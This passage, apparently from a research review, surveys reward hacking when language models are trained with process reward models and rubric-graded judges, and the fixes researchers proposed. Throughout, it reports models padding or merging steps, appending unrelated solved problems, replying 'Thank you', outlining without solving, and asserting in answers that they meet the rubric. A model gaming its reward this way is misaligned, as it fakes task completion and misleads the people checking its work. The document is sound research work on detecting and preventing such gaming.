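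This reward gave the lowest test accuracy of those the team compared. When another method divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model used the opposite trick and put its whole solution into a single step. The PRM usually marked that step as correct, which gave a perfect step score of 1/1.

The same experiments provide good evidence for checking steps. When the reward used only the PRM's final verdict, the model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward depended on whether the answer matched the reference. The PRM still examined every step before giving its verdict, but the number of good steps did not affect the reward. A third method used the step marks only to decide which parts of a solution should share in the reward or blame. It scored 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone, but it also led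 to padding when extra steps were not penalised.

### Good marks for the wrong problem and for an impossible step

The verdict also needed protection. In early runs, Rahman and colleagues put no limits on the form of a solution, and the model learned to append a second problem. Asked about a woman who walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop, it answered 2.5 instead of the correct 204. It then added an unrelated exercise, multiplying a small matrix by −1/2, and solved that correctly. The PRM gave the whole response a score of 1.0.

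With this trick, training rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 updates while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The team fixed the problem with format rules that gave a response zero unless it contained exactly one answer with nothing after it. This fix is simple, and it works because the trick is always visible in the response.

Scoring only the outcome would not have helped. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome scorers as the hardest to game because they rely on known correct answers, but the outcome scorer in Rahman and colleagues' runs had no access to those answers and judged solutions by reading them. It lasted longer than the PRMs but collapsed after about 400 updates.

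A PRM can wrongly reward an appended problem if its scores depend too little on the question. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this by deleting the question and keeping the solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores fell by an average of only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers replaced the question with an unrelated one, many solutions kept their high scores.

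PRMs can also miss plain contradictions within a step. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a step that required 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number can satisfy. The PRM scored the step at 0.973, and the solution went on to a wrong answer. The system repeatedly proposed several next steps, kept the partial solutions that the PRM scored highest and continued from those. Searching for high scores in this way can be enough to select the PRM's mistakes, without any training of the model that writes the steps.

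Song and colleagues traced part of the problem to features of the PRM's internal activity that were stronger on wrong steps with high scores. They corrected each score by averaging over the values that such a feature usually takes, so that its presence no longer affected the score. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. The correction lowered scores by only about 0.04 on average for wrong steps that the PRM had rated highly. A correction of that size would leave the impossible step with a score above 0.9, so the method seems to help mainly where two candidates have similar scores.

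These errors limit how much any change in the way step scores are combined can help. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The only reward was a PRM's score for the last step, so extra steps could not accumulate reward. The reward still climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

AIME problems are very hard for a model of that size, so the low accuracy proves little by itself. In a more informative test, the team reworded the trained model's solutions to problems from the following year without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain came from wording that the PRM scored more highly. Scoring a solution by its worst step also removes the benefit of padding, but it can reward a model for writing almost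 nothing.

### Step rewards that sum to zero

With Delta, the policy keeps the score of its first step. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two methods that remove this advantage. Both come from work on reward shaping for agents that explore. Designers often give those agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, but the bonus can distract them from the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites an agent that kept watching a screen of flashing random images because it could never predict the next one.

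The first method, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), pays out bonuses and later takes them back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a matching function sets what fraction of each past bonus to subtract at each later moment. For step scores, the 2026 version reduces to a very simple rule. Take the average step reward over the whole solution and subtract it from the reward for each step:

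new reward for a step = its PRM reward − the average PRM reward in that solution.

These differences always sum to zero, because the total of the step rewards equals the number of steps times their average. Suppose a solution has eight good steps marked +1 and two bad ones marked −1. The average is 0.6, so each good step earns 0.4 and each bad step earns −1.6, for totals of 3.2 and −3.2. Adding ten trivial steps marked +1 raises the average to 0.8. Each of the 18 good steps then earns 0.2 and each bad step earns −1.8, for totals of 3.6 and −3.6.

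The total includes only the reward for the final answer, whatever scores the PRM gives the steps, so complete solutions rank the same as they would without a PRM. Dividing by the number of steps instead gives an average that the policy can still raise.

The step scores can still affect learning, because they move credit from worse steps to better ones within a solution. But this works only if the training program credits each step separately. If it compares only the totals of whole attempts, the step scores cancel out.

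The second method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes rewards only where they would alter the ranking. Suppose the best correct solution to a question has a step total of 6, and a correct answer adds 1. ADOPS raises a correct solution's step total from 2 to 6, so its final reward is also 7. It lowers a wrong solution's step total from 9 to just under 7, and doesn't change a wrong solution with a step total of 5.

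Forbes and colleagues compared the methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions from many subjects. The dataset labels each step +1 or −1 and records whether each solution's final answer was correct. For every question, the team worked out which solutions would receive the highest total reward under each method. Ideally, all the correct solutions and no wrong ones would tie for the highest reward. The table gives percentages of all stored solutions, 52.2% of which were correct.

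| Step reward | Correct and top | Correct but not top | Wrong but top | Wrong and not top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels, summed | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

With raw labels, only 7.4 of the 52.2 percentage points of correct solutions stayed at the top. This overstates the problem, because a correct solution also counts as an error if it loses to another correct one with more good steps. About 70% of the top-ranked solutions were correct. But ranking longer correct solutions above shorter ones is what pushes solutions from 19 steps to 39.

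Delta kept nearly all the correct solutions at the top, but 13.5% of the stored solutions were wrong ones that also came top. Delta's total still includes the label of the first step, so a wrong solution with a good first step earns 0 + 1 = 1, while a correct one with a bad first step earns 1 − 1 = 0. This test is harder on Delta than its original setting, where Gao and colleagues' weights gave a correct solution at least 5 and a wrong one at most 1, so a wrong solution could never outrank a correct one.

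The perfect scores for GRM and ADOPS confirm that the algebra works on real step labels. They do not measure learning, because the team ranked stored solutions and did not train a model on them. The two methods may differ in practice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) tested both on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. Every version of ADOPS did better than the unmodified exploration bonus, but GRM did not.

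Like potential-based shaping, both methods preserve any faults in the original reward, which here is the check on the final answer. If the checker accepts the bare word "Solution", that response still earns full marks after GRM subtracts the average. A lucky guess still earns as much as a careful derivation, even if the PRM marked every step of the guess as wrong.

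## Models that reasoned at length and did not answer

A model can gain by padding its solutions when every step earns points and no step loses them. An obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models with a PRM that did this. When the step scores were added up in the usual way, the models learned to plan solutions in detail without carrying them out, since a plan contains little that can be wrong.

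### Why planning earned more than solving

The PRM had learned from human labels to give correct steps positive scores and wrong steps negative ones. In one example from training, the model had to rotate a complex number 45 degrees around another. It wrote three planning steps and then six solving steps, and made its first mistake in the second solving step.

The training program normally credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The table shows this credit for each step of this attempt, before the program subtracts an average over other attempts. The last column shows the credit under PURE, the fix Cheng and colleagues proposed.

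| Step | PRM score | Credit with a sum | Credit with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| Planning 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| Planning 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| Solving 1 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| Solving 2 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| Solving 3 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| Solving 4 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| Solving 5 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| Solving 6 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

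When the step scores are summed, the update makes all three planning steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, even the two that the PRM marked as correct. The model would also have scored higher by stopping after the plan, since the planning steps alone total 2.71 and the whole attempt totals 2.54.

Another problem was to find the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12. The model wrote seven steps that described which identities to use but never put in a number. Under the heading "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", it wrote only an instruction to add the results.

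Training with summed scores collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

### Valuing a solution by its worst step

People who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions usually compare the lowest step score in each solution, not the sum, because one wrong step can ruin a solution. Cheng and colleagues applied the same rule to training. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w gets that score as its credit, and later steps get zero. The reasoning is that the earlier steps led to the worst one and the later steps can't change the minimum.

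PURE does this by giving each step score r_i a weight before the training program adds the scores up:

new reward for step i = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / [exp(−r_1 / T) + … + exp(−r_n / T)].

The weights sum to 1, and lower scores get more weight. The ratio of step i's weight to the worst step's is exp(−(r_i − r_w) / T). As T approaches zero, this ratio approaches zero for every step that scores above the minimum, so nearly all the weight goes to the worst step. The sum from any earlier step onwards is then r_w. The table above uses T = 1, which only loosely approximates the minimum but already lowers the credit for the plan below zero and gives the largest penalty to the first mistake. At the team's training value of T = 0.1, the total for the attempt would be −0.66, close to its minimum of −0.70.

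The next table compares the two rules. The first two rows use the scores from the rotation problem, and the others are invented.

| Attempt | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| All nine steps, with mistakes | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| The three planning steps alone | 2.71 | 0.75 |
| Seven planning steps at 0.9 each | 6.30 | 0.90 |
| A correct solution, four steps at 0.9 each | 3.60 | 0.90 |
| The words "Thank you", scored at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

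When a response is scored by its lowest-scoring step, a long plan no longer beats a correct solution. But an extra step can only lower that minimum or leave it unchanged, so the rule encourages a model to write less. A response that contains only a harmless remark can outscore a correct solution if the process reward model (PRM) gives the remark a high score.

In practice, the minimum worked well for a while. The team trained three models on about 8,000 problems and gave the mixed runs known answers for about 800 of them. These are the average scores on the five benchmarks:

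| Model | Before training | Checked answers only | PRM only | PRM, plus checked answers for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Runs with the PRM also needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The mixed reward did better in all three models, but for the model that averaged 53.3, most of its lead came from one contest benchmark, AMC23. That model scored 82.5% on AMC23, while both alternatives scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 46.0, compared with 45.3 for checked answers and 45.4 for the PRM alone. For the other two models, the mixed reward still leads checked answers by more than three points when AMC23 is excluded.

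Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved version of each model, which makes the runs without checked answers look better than they were. Those runs later went wrong, and finding the best version before that point requires a test with known answers.

### One long step, an empty reply and a sudden collapse

PURE's first versions failed in another way, because the training program subtracted the average step reward of the other attempts once for every step in an attempt. If that average is 0.1 and two attempts each have a total reward of 0.8, the one with two steps ends up with 0.6 and the one with eight steps ends up with 0. The model learned to write everything as a single step by leaving out the blank lines that separated steps, a trick that Rahman and colleagues also saw.

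In one such answer, the model tried to find the median of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32. It misplaced a corner and got √545 instead of 30. The PRM had only one step to mark, so it could not show where the mistake was. The team fixed this by making the comparison independent of the number of steps.

The "Thank you" in the table comes from models trained only with the PRM, which eventually replied "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. This kind of PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can accept a pleasantry as the first step of a solution even if no solution follows. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the problem began at about update 270, when the PRM's reward rose while correctness fell sharply. It happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone, and Cheng and colleagues call it inevitable with this design. Using checked answers for a tenth of the problems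 reduced it, and they suggest that a PRM that writes out its assessment might also help.

Checking answers did not make training safe, however. In a run that combined these checks with doubled step rewards, the model's wrong answers had long been wordy and repetitive without visible harm. At update 361, the model began producing long, highly repetitive answers that the checker marked as correct. By update 365, rewards and accuracy had collapsed. The checker assessed only the final answer, so repetitive text earned the same reward as a clear solution.

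The team then gave these answers zero reward, but this did not help much because their detector looked for repeated strings, and the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. The timing supports their view that rewarded repetition caused the collapse. Some doubt remains, since no run showed that removing all such rewards would have prevented the collapse.

### A video editor that kept looking

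The same problem can appear when nobody adds the step scores together. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* describes agents that edit film trailers. Their tasks were to select, order, or trim shots, or to finish the sound and transitions. The agents were versions of Qwen3.5-9B, trained for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested on 81 tasks from six other films.

After each turn, the agent could look at frames, run a command or write its result. A judging model scored each turn +1, 0 or −1, and the training program averaged three such scores. The program compared each turn only with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task, and credited the result to that turn alone. A separate outcome reward measured the finished work. A longer run therefore didn't accumulate step rewards as a padded mathematics solution did.

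The judge's scoring rules may explain why the agents still kept going. The judge gave +1 for new and relevant information and 0 for routine file operations, and a valid output file did not earn credit by itself. For three of the four task types, the answer was a small file, so at a given turn, looking at more footage could score better than writing the answer. Each look might be reasonable, but an agent had at most 100 turns and could use them all before answering.

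The fixed step weight, under which the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, was 0.5. The faded weight also started at 0.5, and between updates 20 and 30 it followed

weight = 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20) / 10]³

for update u. By update 25 it was already down to 0.0625, and from update 30 it stayed at zero. The table gives the results after training.

| Measure | Before training | Outcome only | Fixed step weight | Faded step weight |
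|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Selecting shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Finishing sound and transitions | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Average turns | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Average tool calls | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Runs that hit a budget limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

Under the fixed weight, the agents used twice as many turns to select shots as they did with the outcome reward alone. They scored 0.482, almost the same as the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every shot.

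The exception was finishing the sound and transitions, where even the fixed weight did better than the outcome reward alone. These tasks were the longest, and the judge marked 35.8% of the untrained agent's turns on them as negative, compared with 8.7% to 12.4% on the others. Step scores can separate good turns from bad ones, whereas an outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. This probably explains the gain, though the study did not test it directly.

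Fading the weight more than doubled this gain over the outcome reward, from 0.038 to 0.092, and removed most of the unfinished runs. The overall lead over outcome rewards, 0.447 to 0.413, comes mainly from the 26 finishing tasks. The size of the gain is uncertain because the study reports one training run per method and only AI judges scored those tasks. The share of runs that hit a limit fell from 44.1% to 6.2%, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

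### Step rewards that estimate the chance of success

Fading works only if a reliable outcome reward can take over. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tried to make step rewards safe without one. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling, trains a model to estimate h(t), the probability that step t ruins the solution, given that the earlier steps have not. A ruined solution is one that can no longer reach the correct answer. The estimated chance that a solution is still on track after t steps is

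S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). The estimated chance that a solution's final answer is correct, S(T), is the product of 1 − h(t) over all its steps, so the step rewards add up to log S(T).

For example, three steps that each have a 10% chance of ruining the solution leave a 72.9% chance of success. The reward for each step is about −0.105, and the total is −0.316, which is log 0.729. An extra step with a 1% risk lowers the total by another 0.01. No step can have a positive reward, so adding steps never raises the total.

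Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reward models and no checked answers. With an ordinary PRM, and with one that learned to rank steps, rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell and the responses filled with repetition. In one response, the model set up the formula for the sum of the first nine terms of a sequence and then repeated the phrase "Sum of the first 9 terms". Training with Conditional Reward Modeling stayed stable, and the resulting model averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for PURE and 36.9% for the ordinary PRM.

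Its most striking result was 43.3% on AIME24, the 2024 AIME problems, where PURE scored 26.6%. The average across six benchmarks is better evidence than this score. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gap is just five of them. When the team added checked answers, the AIME24 score fell to 33.3%, although the average rose slightly to 49.7%. On AMC23, PURE did better, by 70.0% to 67.5%.

The method derives its rewards from potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential, but the 1999 guarantee gives less protection here than it seems to. The guarantee preserves the ranking set by an original reward, and these runs had no original reward for correct answers. The potential also doesn't return to zero at the end. The policy maximises the reward model's estimate that its answer is correct, so a response can still earn a high reward when that estimate is wrong. An empty reply would earn the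 highest possible total, zero, if the reward model assigned it no risk.

The team's comparisons show that both the estimate and its exact form matter. When they replaced log(1 − h) with 1 − h, using the same probabilities, the policy gamed the reward. Responses became very short, and accuracy on AIME24 was 13.3%. Taking the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores led to the same kind of failure. Those rewards can't be positive either, so ruling out positive rewards is not enough to prevent gaming.

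### Credit for the correct opening of a failed solution

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which uses the PRM only to find the first mistake in a solution whose final answer is wrong. Every token in a correct solution gets a credit of 1. In a failed solution, tokens before the first mistake get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The training program then subtracts the group's average. The model can still learn from the openings of failed solutions, even when every attempt at a problem fails.

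Failed attempts often have a correct opening to reward. The PRM found at least one correct step before the first mistake in 88% of 3,000 failed attempts, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. Liu and colleagues also took 30 problems from the 2025 AIME and restarted failed attempts from their correct openings. The model then solved eight problems that it had failed in all 32 of its original attempts. But the comparison favours the restarts, because the model got 32 new tries from each opening, or up to 1,024 per problem.

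The training results are more convincing. Compared with outcome rewards, VPPO raised the average across eight benchmarks from 33.7% to 35.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 36.6% to 38.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 42.9% to 44.8% for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. Part of this gain came from no longer dividing by the group's spread. Without that division, outcome rewards alone reached 34.0%, 37.0% and 43.3%, so the correct openings account for the remaining 1.0 to 1.5 points.

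VPPO closes one of the loopholes in PURE. If a response lacks a correct final answer and the PRM finds no mistake in it, the whole response gets zero, so a reply of "Thank you" earns nothing. But the first version of VPPO had a new loophole, because it recognised steps by labels such as "Step 1" and the model learned to split its work into smaller steps. For example, a 100-token step that goes wrong in its last ten tokens earns nothing as a single step, but earns credit for 90 tokens if the model splits it into ten.

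On a question about two linear functions, a model trained this way reached the right answer in 26 steps, while one trained with the repaired reward reached it in four. The repaired reward gives no credit for the last part of each correct opening, so splitting a step near the mistake earns little or nothing. By default, the uncredited part has as many tokens as the question. With the repair, the number of steps stayed much lower, and the average for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.4% to 35.4%.

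A model could still gain by lengthening its opening. Suppose two failed attempts each have 400 tokens. One makes a mistake after 100 tokens and averages 0.125 per token. The other spends 300 tokens on safe restatements before its mistake and averages 0.375. The cut at the end reduces both figures but leaves the second attempt ahead. A correct solution still scores higher than either, so the danger is greatest on problems the model almost never solves. Liu and colleagues do not report this kind of padding, but they found that raising the credit for openings from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the average to 33.0%, below the result of training on outcomes alone.

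The PRM's errors matter less here than when its scores are the reward. On a benchmark of labelled solutions, it placed the first mistake too late in 7.3% of cases, which would reward wrong steps. It placed the mistake too early in 25.0%, which only withholds some deserved credit. These rates come from stored solutions, though, and a policy in training could learn to produce the kinds of mistakes the PRM flags too late.

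### DeepSeek-R1's verdict

Cheng and colleagues note that the 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with checked answers, classed PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt. Some later evidence supports that judgment. All of PURE's runs without checked answers ended in gaming, and the video agents did worse overall with a permanent step reward than without one.

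The successes came from much smaller models, with at most 9 billion parameters, and don't show that a PRM would have improved a model as large as DeepSeek-R1. When every problem had a known correct answer, as in VPPO's experiments, the PRM added only a point or two. That gain could still be worthwhile, since VPPO's PRM made each update take only about 1.1 times as long. But a developer with plenty of checkable problems could reasonably do without a PRM.

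The case for PRMs is stronger when checked answers are scarce or tasks are long. PURE's mixed runs had checked answers for only a tenth of their problems but still beat training with checked answers for all of them. On the longest video tasks, a temporary step reward raised the score from 0.201 to 0.293. DeepSeek's verdict is about training, but PRMs can also be used to choose among finished answers. When Cheng and colleagues used theirs to choose among 1,024 answers to each MATH problem, accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer.

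## Rubrics that give credit for half-met criteria

Much of what people want from language models, such as medical advice or an explanation of a research field, has no single correct answer to check against. Rubric-based reinforcement learning can train models on such tasks. For each question, a developer writes or generates a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a judging model marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

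*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early paper on the method, sorts criteria into essential ones, whose omission invalidates the answer, important ones, optional ones and pitfalls. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues that rubrics also help where a checkable answer exists, because a mark for the final answer doesn't measure the reasoning. Some researchers use rubrics to catch unsound steps in mathematics. A rubric is also easier to inspect than a reward model's single number, since a developer can see which criteria contributed to the score.

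### From criteria to a reward

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) includes part of a rubric for a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature. An answer earns 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water is not always 7, 9 points for mentioning that water absorbs heat when it ionises, and 4 points for noting that a pH reading should come with its temperature. If these were the only criteria, an answer that met the first two would score 19/23, or 0.83.

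Some rubrics also give negative weights to things an answer should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the company Scale AI, use a formula that covers both kinds:

R = [Σ w_k g_k (over positive weights) + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) (over negative weights)] / Σ |w_k|.

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not.

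A rubric therefore gives partial credit for the answer as a whole, but each criterion is all or nothing. This matters when a criterion has two parts. One criterion in the Scale AI study requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. An answer that states only the first part should earn nothing for this criterion. If the judge passes it, the answer earns the criterion's full weight, including false credit for the second part.

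Suppose a rubric has ten such criteria with equal weights. One answer meets six of them in full and skips the other four, so it scores 0.6. Another answer gives only part A of all ten and should score 0. If the judge passes a half-met criterion with probability q, the second answer scores q on average, which is higher than the first answer's score whenever q is above 0.6.

A lower q still distorts what the model learns. Adding part A to the four skipped criteria raises the first answer's average score by 0.4q, even if the model doesn't know what part B is. Adding B after A raises the average by only 0.1 × (1 − q) per criterion. At q = 0.8 that is 0.02, a fifth of the 0.1 that the rubric's author intended.

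### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much this kind of error affects training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the judge's score and the panel's comes from the marking. The panel's marks were not used in training.

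Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 updates, they took the criteria that the judge now credited but had not credited 25 updates earlier, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits.

For example, if the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 10, 6 and 4, and the whole panel rejects the first, the rate is 50%. A credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel model accepts it, so the rate tends to be an underestimate.

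| Field and judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the two judges differed by only nine points in their agreement with the panel, which would look tolerable in a one-off evaluation. The difference grew during training, and across both fields the weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the other judge. Larger models had the same problem. When the team trained versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters under the weak judge, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

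The panel also makes mistakes. Its members matched human experts' pass or fail marks about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, so some of the strong judge's 15–28% may be the panel's own error. Chance could also explain part of the rise under the weak judge. A model's answers vary from one check to the next, so the judge will newly credit some criteria by chance. As real improvements run out, these chance credits make up a larger share of the new credit, even if the model exploits the judge no more than before.

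Scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, help show whether the model got worse. Under the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 in 200 updates, then slipped to 0.277 by update 450. The paper says this lost 25% of the gain, but the figure calculated from its printed scores is 19%. Under the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The decline under the weak judge is modest, and each setting had only one training run. But a developer watching the weak judge's reward would have had no reason to stop, because it kept rising until the end or very near it.

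Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows while training teaches the model to anticipate the criteria. In every run it was narrowest within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. The model still had much to learn. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not, and training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

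### What the judges got wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits, which the team sorted with the help of language models.

| Type of error | Share | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| Half-met criteria | 36.0% | Accepted some of the required parts as all of them |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | Filled in a claim or reason that the answer left out |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | Accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic |

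Nearly all the half-met cases were criteria that required both A and B, and these made up 32.9% of the total. The judge already had instructions to pass a criterion only if every part was met, so clearer instructions are unlikely to be enough. The shares barely changed between judges, fields or stages of training. The model seems to have benefited from more of the mistakes the judges were already making, without finding a new kind.

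In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether graders give credit for content that an answer doesn't state. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete whatever the criterion required, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the general remarks were deleted instead, the two graders still gave the credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, so removing the required content made surprisingly little difference.

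In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether this varied by region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met. To fix this, Fan and Yoon have the judge score three things separately: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three. The stent answer would then get no credit for this criterion, provided the judge notices that the question is missing.

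### Credit for claiming to be correct

A model can also include in its answer the verdict that the judge is supposed to reach. Wang and colleagues saw this in the science runs for *OPD Before RL*. For a physics question that required a long derivation, one trained model wrote that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks, while a second model that wrote out actual formulas scored 0.648.

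The first model started by imitating answers from a larger model, which had seen the rubrics and been told to maximise the score. Reinforcement learning then made the claims of success more common. By update 600, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of its answers. The team regraded those answers with the same judge, now telling it to ignore the claims and quote the text that met each criterion. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

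The second model was instead trained to match, on answers it wrote itself, the word-by-word probabilities of a larger model that could see the rubric. Its average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the team regraded very few of its answers because just 1.7% contained the suspicious phrases. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini marked every answer strictly, and the second method still scored higher on these science questions. It scored 0.735 against 0.682 with a 3-billion-parameter model, but only 0.829 against 0.815 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

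Removing the instruction to maximise the score did not solve the problem. In another run, the larger model was told only to write complete answers, but the trained model gradually began writing outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance but did neither itself, and it still received 30 out of 30 points. Regrading lowered that run's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

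In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which mistakes a judge will make or when a model will find them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that plants a known one. The reward is

rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0).

Qwen3-4B was trained on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. The planted preferences were for certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format. Gaming began when the two scores had diverged and the preferred feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

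| Training task | Planted preference | Odds ratio early in training | Gaming began at update |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 updates. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers, so training on the task itself would reinforce it. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, which probably explains why the model took so long to learn that it raised the reward. Two further runs, with blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, showed no gaming. There are only six cases, but the pattern held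 when the team varied the size of the bonus.

Self-praise did the most damage once the model found it. That run finished at 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted preference. The run with blessing phrases finished at 43.2, slightly above its starting score, so it lost most of the benefit of training. The bonus was worth half of a perfect rubric score, which may be larger than most natural biases, so the testbed is better evidence of the order in which models find loopholes than of how much harm to expect.

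### Correct marking of an incomplete rubric

A better judge cannot fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model trained under the strong judge. The three panel models compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

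On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness. It lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness, and its overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. The judges had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors, which favoured the original somewhat. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but a different prompt might have given a smaller gap. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

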